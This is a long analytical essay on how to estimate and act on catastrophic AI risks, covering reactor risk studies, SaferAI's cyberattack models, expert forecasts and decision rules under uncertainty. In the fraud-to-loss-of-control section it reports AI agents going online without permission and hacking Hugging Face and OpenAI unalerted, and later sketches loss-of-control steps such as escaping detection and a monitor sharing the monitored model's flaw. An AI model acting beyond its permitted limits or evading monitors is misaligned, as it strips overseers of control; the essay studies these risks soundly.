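Numerical probabilities can also be unclear, because people can agree on a number and still disagree about whether it is alarming. Hickman defends numbers as clearer than words such as "unlikely", which people interpret in very different ways. But Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

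### Deciding not to act

A government that does nothing about a risk is also making a judgment about it. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the original essay. If forecasts are too unreliable to show that restrictions are needed, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger? Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start. *Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting but doesn't make it safe.

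Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the two sides have different burdens of proof, because only one wants to restrict freedom. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they develop this into three tests. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it responds to anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

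Putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI is a political principle, and unreliable forecasts don't by themselves support it. Drug regulators put the burden on companies, which can't sell a new medicine until trials support its safety. Applying that rule to AI would be difficult because no trial could show that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. But a society could reasonably put some of the burden on developers, and the lack of base rates doesn't show that doing so would be wrong.

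Narayanan and Kapoor's more practical answer is to choose policies that do well across many estimates. Their examples from 2025 include early warning systems, mandatory reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and more research into risks. Hickman asks what range of estimates they have in mind, and the cost formula for thresholds can supply one. A measure that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss by a fifth is worth buying if that chance is above 0.5%, so officials who estimate the chance at 1% and 20% can both support it. If the measure costs $2 billion, the threshold rises to 10%, which is between their estimates, and they have to settle their disagreement.

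Robust policies therefore tend to be cheap or to have other benefits, and may be too weak if the risk is high. Englander asks for policies that also help in that case. Some choices can't satisfy everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open model releases would spread power and strengthen defences if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend cautiously promoting such releases. That advice makes sense only if loss of control is unlikely enough, so they too rely on an unstated rough probability. Formal methods exist for making such decisions with a range of probabilities.

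A policymaker also needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, and the total probability doesn't show that. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. Another reader of the essay observed that AI has no such natural baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. Experts answering the AI survey's "business as usual" question had to guess how far those efforts would go.

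### Four risks and the records they lack

The argument applies with different force to different AI risks, depending on what is missing from the record:

| Risk | Existing record | What is missing | How much of the argument applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Many years of reported losses | A stable process | Very little |
| Cyberattack | Many attacks, mostly limited in damage | A tested link between small and very large attacks | The lack of a theory |
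| Misuse of biology | Natural pandemics and a few deliberate attacks | AI's contribution | The lack of past cases, for that contribution |
| Loss of control | A few recent incidents | Anything close to a catastrophe | All of it |

For fraud, forecasters can publish their reasoning and check their forecasts against the FBI's figures each year, although the process behind the losses keeps changing. A government can also act on harm that has already happened. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against strict AI safety laws doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

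Estimating the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, like that of a large asteroid impact, requires extrapolating from smaller events. Suppose attacks costing at least $10 billion happen once every ten years on average. If attacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare, the chance of a $100 billion attack within five years is about 5%. If they are only about three times as rare, the chance is about 15%. The 10% threshold falls between these two estimates. Attackers can also change the relationship between cost and frequency by finding new methods, a problem that doesn't arise with asteroids.

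Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers should study the warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet. They say that cybersecurity specialists have no tradition of modelling such disasters. This gap may be temporary, since there is no theory partly because few people have tried to build one.

Preparing for pandemics can be justified without estimating any risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report, from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The report put the cost of preparing at $1–2 per person a year in most countries, or roughly $8–16 billion worldwide. If preparation prevented half of a $5 trillion loss, it would pay for itself at a yearly probability of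 about 0.3–0.6%, even without counting the lives saved. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people, and one such pandemic a century would mean a yearly probability of about 1%, which is above that threshold.

That calculation supports spending on vaccines and hospitals whether or not AI makes an attack more likely. It can't justify restricting a model, because the case for a restriction depends on how much the model helps an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defenses on the later steps an attacker must complete, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA, since this also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

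Loss of control is the hardest case, although some incidents are now on record. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had gone online without permission and carried out unapproved activities. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that groups of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that companies would catch badly behaved systems in less important work before trusting them with more important work. The incidents caused no known harm to ordinary people, so they don't refute that argument, but they show that agents can act outside their permitted limits on another company's systems.

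Researchers can now count such incidents and forecast how many will follow. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from £1 billion or a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. The smaller losses are observable and may help predict larger ones. But nobody yet knows how the frequency of minor incidents relates to the chance of a catastrophe. A rise could mean that systems are becoming harder to control, or that companies are running many more agents and getting better at detecting their failures.

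## Estimating a risk from its parts

By 1975 no commercial power reactor in the United States of the type then in general use had melted its fuel, so nobody could calculate a base rate for such accidents. But pumps had failed, valves had stuck and operators had made mistakes, and engineers had records of how often. A meltdown requires several of these failures together, so an analyst can estimate its probability by multiplying the chances of the individual steps:

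P(disaster) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Some AI catastrophes may also be chains of familiar steps. A reader who can't judge an expert's 20% estimate for a catastrophic cyberattack may be able to judge her estimate of how often attackers get past a particular defence. But the overall estimate is only right if the analyst has included the right steps and connected them correctly, which good data about each step can't show.

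### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated US reactors, chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study estimating the danger they posed. The study took about 60 people three years. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number.

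US plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. At the usual 5% level, that record could rule out only melt rates above about 1.5% per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team estimated a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, about 300 times lower, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails after 1 in 100 breaks, the chance of a melt by that route is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The team added up the routes, then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data to estimate deaths.

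| Deaths soon after the accident | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

Each row gives an exceedance probability for a different harm size. A regulator with a threshold for 1,000 deaths could have compared it directly with the last row. The team put the uncertainty in these probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

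### Failures with a shared cause

An earlier attempt showed how badly multiplying probabilities can go wrong. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that a contractor in the mid-1960s put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Atomic Energy Commission recognised that the contractor had not dealt properly with failures that share a cause.

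Suppose a reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both, they fail together about 1 time in 900. Each pump's failure rate is the same in both cases, so testing the pumps separately would not reveal the difference.

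WASH-1400 included some shared causes of failure. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the method was sound but that the study greatly understated its uncertainty because of thin data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of shared causes. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, because the study also ignored that operators can improvise during an accident, which would reduce the risk. They added that no event tree can be proved complete, so any total is open to revision.

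*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor's report by Science Applications, Inc., estimated that WASH-1400's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. Even a defender of WASH-1400 who thought reactors were safer than it had claimed agreed that its error bars were much too narrow.

In a policy statement on 18 January 1979, the NRC accepted the reviewers' findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared reactors favourably with other dangers, and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method. Staff could use it to compare alternative designs or rank accident sequences, provided they took account of the criticisms, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

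This distinction matters for threshold ratings because if an analyst makes the same mistake about two designs, much of it may cancel out when she compares them, but all of it remains when she compares either one with a fixed limit. An NRC staff survey from December 1978 had identified three uses of WASH-1400 that needed reconsideration, including one in which staff had used the core-melt probability as a benchmark for a numerical safety target.

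### What Three Mile Island showed

Two months after the policy statement, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators misread their instruments and shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. Safety work before WASH-1400 had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than people had thought. According to the NRC, the accident saved the report's reputation. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the method gradually became a central part of reactor regulation.

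According to Bartel, the study had identified the general kind of accident that occurred at Three Mile Island and had correctly predicted that the containment would hold in such a case. It did not include the exact sequence of events at the plant, which had a different design from the two the team had analysed.

The accident was evidence that WASH-1400's estimate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was too low, although one event is not enough to establish a rate. US plants had probably run for 400 to 500 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate the chance of any core melt would have been about 2%. A later NRC programme used accidents and near misses from 1969 to 1979 to estimate the frequency of severe core damage. Its upper figure was 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year, which is 90 times WASH-1400's figure for a core melt, although the two terms do not cover quite the same accidents.

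WASH-1400's estimates for individual parts were closer to operating experience. NRC analysts found that many of the failure rates seen in operation were within a factor of ten of the study's. That is reasonably accurate for one part, but if two parts are each ten times too low, their product is a hundred times too low. Bartel reports that the NRC's 1990 assessment, which had 15 more years of data, found plants safer than WASH-1400 had. Experience therefore supported the study's account of how accidents happen more clearly than its estimate of the total risk.

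### SaferAI's models of cyberattack

SaferAI, an AI risk-management organisation, has applied the same approach to criminals and governments that use AI for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, for attackers ranging from amateur fraudsters to the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected annual loss:

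loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker must complete every stage of an attack, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each stage. Suppose 100 groups make 20 attempts each a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the loss rises about fivefold, to $506 million.

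The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. They used police and industry data, mostly from before criminals had widely adopted AI, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed each model. The data were weak because attackers don't publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks.

The estimate of AI's effect relied on two tests of hacking skill. Cybench consists of 40 problems from security competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. An analyst can then enter a new system's test results and get a new loss estimate without repeating the survey.

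The link between a test score and a crime is the weakest part of the model. Neither test measures the ability to deceive people, for instance, though many attacks depend on it. Once a system has solved every problem in both tests, the model can't reflect further improvement.

### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues collected the judgments with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a form of the Delphi method. For each quantity, an expert gives her best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies within that range. She might answer 30%, with a range from 15% to 50% and 80% confidence. She chooses the range before stating her confidence in it, which is meant to reduce the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. The experts then discuss one another's numbers and reasons, and answer again privately.

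The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds. The experts covered only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small companies, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. That model alone required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model answer in the role of five specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

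The human experts' answers had some weaknesses common in surveys. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The researchers checked whether experts whose best guesses were further from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This correlation measures consistency within the group, not the accuracy of the estimates.

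### What the models estimate

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss. In all nine, a system able to solve every problem in both tests would raise it above the 2025 level. No single factor was responsible for most of the increase across the models.

The models for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies showed a lower loss with 2025 systems than with no AI. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools might hinder a skilled attacker. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall may therefore come from the estimation method.

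In the ransomware model for small companies, the probabilities given by human and simulated experts differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total loss estimated from the human experts' figures could be more than ten times that from the simulated experts'. Replacing one panel with the other could therefore change the risk rating, even though their probabilities were close.

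The human estimates were also very uneven. The researchers combined them using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's stated ranges and multiplies the values. With AI, more than three-quarters of the simulated losses were below the average.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They have not yet tested the models against records of real incidents.

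### From expected loss to exceedance probability

SaferAI's simulations produce average annual losses. If 1,200 of 10,000 simulated averages are above $1 billion, an analyst can be 12% confident that the long-run average is above $1 billion, but she might misreport this as a 12% chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year. The two statements are nearly the same for ransomware against small companies, where many small losses add up to a fairly steady total, but very different for rare disasters. For example, an average of $1 billion a year could come from a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion, with no loss in most years.

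For a rare disaster, the analyst needs the expected number of successful attacks per year, *λ*. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one within *T* years is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*λT*)

Suppose attempts that could cause a $100 billion loss occur at random, on average once a year, and an analyst considers success rates of 1%, 2% and 5% equally likely. Over five years, these rates give exceedance probabilities of 4.9%, 9.5% and 22.1%. The average is 12.2%, although only one of the three values is above 10%. The model gives both an exceedance probability and the analyst's confidence that it is above the 10% threshold, which here is one in three.

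*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar models for setting AI risk thresholds, partly because analysts can revise one factor when new evidence arrives. The paper describes how soon they may need to do so. In early 2025 a criminal directed an AI system through a series of extortion attempts, and by November Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI system carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Data on how many attempts a human team can make in a year are of little use for estimating the risk from attacks like that group's.

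### Asking for the total instead

After SaferAI presented its models online in 2026, a critic suggested that security experts would do better to read a full description of a new AI system and estimate the total annual damage directly, instead of judging dozens of factors from test scores. His example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose test scores he considered a poor guide to its likely effects. He wanted experts to explain their reasoning, with calculations where useful, but to reach the final estimate themselves rather than take it from the organisers' formula.

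He thought nuclear engineers gained more from such models than cybersecurity analysts would, because criminals respond to incentives and pumps don't. Criminals attack more when attacks are more profitable, and companies spend more on defence when they are losing money. Governments might step in if losses became severe, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. An expert who estimates the total can take these responses into account, whereas SaferAI's models hold defences constant.

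The modellers agreed that this was probably the models' biggest drawback, and that treating the factors as independent was a limitation. Assuming independence can greatly change a threshold rating. Suppose there will be either 100 or 300 successful attacks next year, and each will cost either $1 million or $3 million, with both values equally likely in each case. Annual losses would reach a threshold of $800 million only if both the number of attacks and the cost per attack were high.

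| How the number of attacks and their cost are related | Expected loss | Chance of losing over $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $400 million | 25% |
| Both high or both low, because profit attracts attackers | $500 million | 50% |
| One high when the other is low, because defenders respond | $300 million | 0% |

Experts could agree on every factor and still disagree about which row applies. The expected loss changes by $100 million in either direction, while the exceedance probability can range from zero to 50%. Modellers can link the factors mathematically, but someone then has to estimate the strength of the link, and SaferAI's modellers doubted that experts could do this well.

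They also defended narrow questions, which their experts had found easier to answer and to agree on. They cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a quantity into parts improved people's estimates, but acknowledged that the findings might not apply here and that combining the parts could undo the gain.

The critic replied that easy agreement was a poor reason to prefer the method. If experts agree about the parts but not about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. The modellers answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. Narrow questions ensure that they all consider the same attack, so any remaining difference is a real disagreement.

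The critic has the better case on the size of the total, because estimating each factor carefully can't make up for leaving out how defenders would react. The modellers are more convincing on how to reduce the risk, since a single total doesn't show whether a company should prevent break-ins or limit the damage afterwards, although experts could explain their views on this separately. The NRC reached a similar position in 1979, when it kept the study's comparisons but stopped relying on its overall figure.

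Organisers can ask experts for both a direct estimate and estimates of the separate factors. If an expert's direct estimate is $2 billion but her factors multiply to $200 million, she can explain the difference, and her explanation may reveal something the formula leaves out. SaferAI's modellers want to compare the two approaches in this way but have lacked the time and money. Forecasters could also use each method to predict the next year's reported cybercrime losses and see which came closer, which would be a fairer test than argument.

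### A forecast with a condition

A simpler way to divide a risk is to ask how likely it is if some event happens and how likely it is otherwise. If *C* is the event, then

P(harm) = P(*C*) × P(harm, given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(harm, given not *C*)

The Forecasting Research Institute used a condition of this kind in a 2025 survey on AI and epidemics. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The condition was that an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The specialists' median estimates were:

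| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over five years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI matches the virologists | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| AI matches them, with safeguards | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The safeguards included protections against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. By these estimates, they would remove more than 90% of the increase. Even without safeguards, the five-year figure is below 10%, and it is for a harm of 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the million used in the AI survey.

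The median specialist did not expect AI to meet the condition until after 2030. Tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already met it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Suppose a specialist had given a 5% chance that such a system would exist in 2025. Her overall risk estimate for the year would have been about 0.36% (0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.3%). Once she learned of the result, her estimate should have risen to 1.5%, about four times as high, even though her view of how much the capability would raise the risk had not changed.

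This is why it helps to separate the condition from its consequences. The specialists were badly wrong about when a system would pass the test, but their estimate of the consequences if one did could still be useful. A government that had agreed to require safeguards once a system passed would have known when to act.

However, a specialist who expects a capability to arrive in the 2030s may imagine it in a world where AI is also better at many other things and more people know how to use it. Part of her 1.5% estimate could come from those other changes. If so, a narrow test result in 2025 might raise the risk by less than she had said. The organisers could check by asking the specialists again after the condition has been met, with a description of the actual system.

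### Which AI risks have usable parts

Estimating a risk from its parts works best for fraud and common cyberattacks, because analysts can test the total as well as the factors and can replace old figures as criminals change their methods. For attacks on power or water systems, specialists know the stages an attacker must complete, but they have far fewer cases for estimating how often attackers complete them all or how much damage would follow. A model can help compare defences against such attacks, but its total may be too uncertain to place above or below a 10% threshold.

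Analysts can divide the risk of biological misuse into the number of people who would attempt an attack, their chance of success and the spread of the disease. Past epidemics help them estimate the spread, but provide little evidence about attackers' intent or AI's contribution, which may affect the result most. SaferAI has begun to extend its method to biological and other weapons.

Researchers have not yet agreed on a chain of events that leads to loss of control. They can list steps, such as an AI system acquiring a harmful goal, escaping detection and gaining access to important computers, but they have little evidence about the probability of each. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. If a company uses copies of one model to do its work and to monitor that work, a single flaw could make both fail, much as one maintenance mistake can disable two pumps. A system that deliberately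 evades one safeguard may also adapt to the next. SaferAI's modellers are taking a more qualitative approach to this risk.

Power centralization and the loss of a shared sense of reality are even harder to divide into parts, because they may come about through many gradual changes, with no initial failure to start an event tree from. When data are inadequate, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method to map possible accidents and stating the limits of knowledge, without pressure to produce numbers beyond rough bounds. An AI developer could do the same for loss of control by drawing the routes to an accident and marking which safeguards would stop each one and which routes have only one safeguard.

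## Deciding with ranges instead of a single probability

When data are poor, an analyst may be unable to defend a single probability but still able to defend a range. An official can apply a threshold to a range, but she then has three possible verdicts instead of two:

- If the whole range is at or above the threshold, the risk is high.
- If the whole range is below the threshold, the risk is not high.
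- If the range includes values on both sides, the rating is undetermined.

With a 10% threshold, a range of 12–30% makes a risk high, 0.1–4% makes it not high, and 1–20% leaves the rating undetermined. Replacing that last range with a single figure would hide this uncertainty about the rating. The range's midpoint is 10.5%, which is above the threshold, but the geometric mean of its endpoints is 4.5%, which is below it.

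The official needs to know only that the two ends of the range are defensible, not how likely each value within it is. The ends might come from an optimistic and a pessimistic model, as in the Red List guidelines, or from rival reference classes. Freitas-Groff's figures for human extinction from AI by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so a 10% threshold would leave that risk undetermined. The AI survey's published intervals can't be used this way because they are ranges for the experts' average opinion.

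### Belief and Plausibility

One way to get a range is to ask an expert how much evidence she has on each side. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) recommends this for AI, using two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics from the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four faces could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

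The same information fits into three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, [*C*, *N*, *I*] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

An expert who gives a catastrophe a 25% chance could have very different triplets in mind. Lohn's examples lead to different verdicts with a 10% threshold:

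| What the expert might mean by 25% | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows a lot, and most of it points to safety | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | High |
| She knows almost nothing either way | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | Undetermined |
| She has some evidence of danger and none of safety | [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | High |

In the last row, the expert uses "probability" to mean what Lohn calls Belief. His formula would convert her triplet to a probability of 100%, even if her evidence of danger were only 0.01. The formula leaves out *I*, which is reasonable for a die whose hidden faces probably resemble the others but not for an expert who has hardly any evidence. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would convert the middle triplet to a probability of about 50% instead of 25%.

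Lohn also considers an earlier study in which a group of worried forecasters gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a group of sceptics gave it 0.1%. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05%, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the worried group. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Their probabilities are on opposite sides of a 10% threshold, but both of these triplets would leave the rating undetermined. Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, so this is only a possibility. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

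### Combining experts who conflict

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining their answers, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If those remainders represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%.

If the remainders are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. The analyst multiplies each of the first expert's numbers by each of the second's. The product for catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and for no catastrophe it is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty of catastrophe meets the other's certainty of safety. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.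 Under Yager's rule, she counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn's results, with a 10% threshold added, are:

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% | High |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% | Not high |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% | Undetermined |

The same two experts' estimates can therefore lead to any of the three verdicts. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's own figure because Dempster's rule is for independent evidence, so each expert's evidence of safety adds to the other's. AI specialists who have read the same papers are not independent, so for them Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which, more like an average, gives a result between the two experts' figures.

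Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts disagree strongly. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% certain that the patient has concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis to which both give any weight, so the rule makes it 100% certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would instead leave the diagnosis almost completely unknown, which is more sensible but gives little help in choosing a treatment.

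Lohn acknowledges that there are several rules for combining experts' answers and that their strange and varied results are an important shortcoming. He also warns that after combining conflicting answers, an analyst can't always treat Belief and Plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a probability. The three-verdict rule requires treating them that way. The two extra questions are useful without any combination rule, because an official can read each expert's answers separately.

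### Letting the stakes set the range

A range that includes every defensible value will often straddle the threshold, while a narrow one leaves out values that some experts take seriously. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposed choosing the width according to the stakes, so that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a person should have in a belief before relying on it.

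In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), Hill illustrates this with two urns of black and white balls. You have watched a million draws from one urn, and half were black. You know nothing about the other. Your best estimate of the chance that the next ball is black is 50% for both urns, so under standard decision theory you should be equally willing to bet on either. Many people prefer to bet on the urn they have watched, and Hill considers this reasonable. For the unknown urn, you might use 50% for a $1 bet, a range of 25–75% for a much larger bet, and 0–100% for a billion-dollar bet. For the familiar urn, you could stay very close to 50% whatever the stakes.

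These ranges are nested, and the wider ones deserve more confidence because they exclude less. For public decisions, Hill would have experts supply the ranges and policymakers decide how much confidence the stakes require. When an expert reports an ordinary range of 1–20%, a reader can't tell whether her evidence is weak or she is just cautious. In Hill's account, she reports only what the evidence supports, and policymakers, who have the authority to do so, choose how cautious to be.

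*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies the account to hurricane insurance. One leading firm combines 13 hurricane models, some of which make incompatible assumptions about the Atlantic climate. The usual practice is to take a weighted average of the models, but the weights come from a record of only about 300 storms, and different scoring methods would give different weights.

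In a simplified example, an insurer will pay $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. Holding that capital costs $5,000, so the lowest profitable price is $5,000 plus the expected payout. Estimates of the chance of a strike from ten models range from 0.61% to 0.92%. The insurer starts with the best model's estimate and widens the range by adding the next best models in turn. It decides that a contract this important requires medium confidence, which means including the best five models. It then uses the highest of those five estimates. The last row of the table shows the same method for a more cautious insurer.

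| Method | Probability used | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |
| Medium confidence (five models) | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence (nine models) | 0.91% | $5,910 |

Underwriters told Roussos and colleagues that they make adjustments like the doubling. Doubling produces a probability well above any of the ten models' estimates, so the insurer would lose customers for no scientific reason.

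The method is only as good as its set of models, because a range drawn from ten models leaves out anything that all ten omit. For most AI catastrophes, nobody has a tested model. Organisers could instead build nested ranges from experts' answers, starting with the middle answers and widening outward. For the ten invented answers used earlier, which ran from 1% to 50%, the middle two give a range of 3–5% and the middle six give 2–20%. Suppose the threshold for high risk is 10%. A minor decision would use the narrower range, which is entirely below the threshold, so the risk would be rated not high. An important decision would use the wider range, which includes the threshold, so the rating would be undetermined.

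### Two policies and a range of 1% to 20%

Suppose officials are considering two policies against a possible $100 billion loss. A light policy costs $0.1 billion and removes 20% of the risk, and a strict one costs $2.1 billion and removes 60%. Experts have medium confidence that the chance of the loss is between 6% and 12%, and high confidence that it is between 1% and 20%. The table shows each policy's cost plus the expected loss that remains, in billions of dollars.

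| Policy | If the chance is 1% | 6% | 12% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| Light | 0.9 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 16.1 |
| Strict | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 10.1 |

Both ranges include 10%, so a rating with that threshold is undetermined at either level of confidence. But officials who need only medium confidence can still choose a policy, because the strict policy is cheapest at every probability from 6% to 12%. The choice between the strict and light policies depends on whether the probability is above 5%, the point at which the strict policy becomes cheaper.

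If officials require high confidence, the range includes both 1%, where the light policy is better, and 20%, where the strict one is. Under Hill's account, they can then choose between decision rules. Under the unanimity rule, they prefer one policy to another only if it does better at every probability in the range. They can reject doing nothing, because the light policy always beats it, but they can't rank the light and strict policies. Under the maximin rule, they compare each policy's worst result, which occurs at 20% for all of them, and choose the strict policy.

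### When the range doesn't settle the choice

Critics of ranges can point out that the unanimity rule failed to pick a policy in the case where the stakes were highest. In Hill's account this will happen often, since higher stakes call for a wider range. Defenders can reply that if the evidence doesn't favour either policy, a method that always picks one must rely on something other than the evidence. But officials still have to act. Bradley argues in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that existing theories are incomplete because they take the size of the set of estimates as given, when decision-makers have to settle it before they can choose.

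If no policy is best at every probability in the range, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. The economist Truman Bewley, who proposed the unanimity rule, suggested that people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better at every probability they consider. Officials who start with no policy would then adopt the light one and stop there, but the same officials with the same evidence would keep the strict policy if it were already law.

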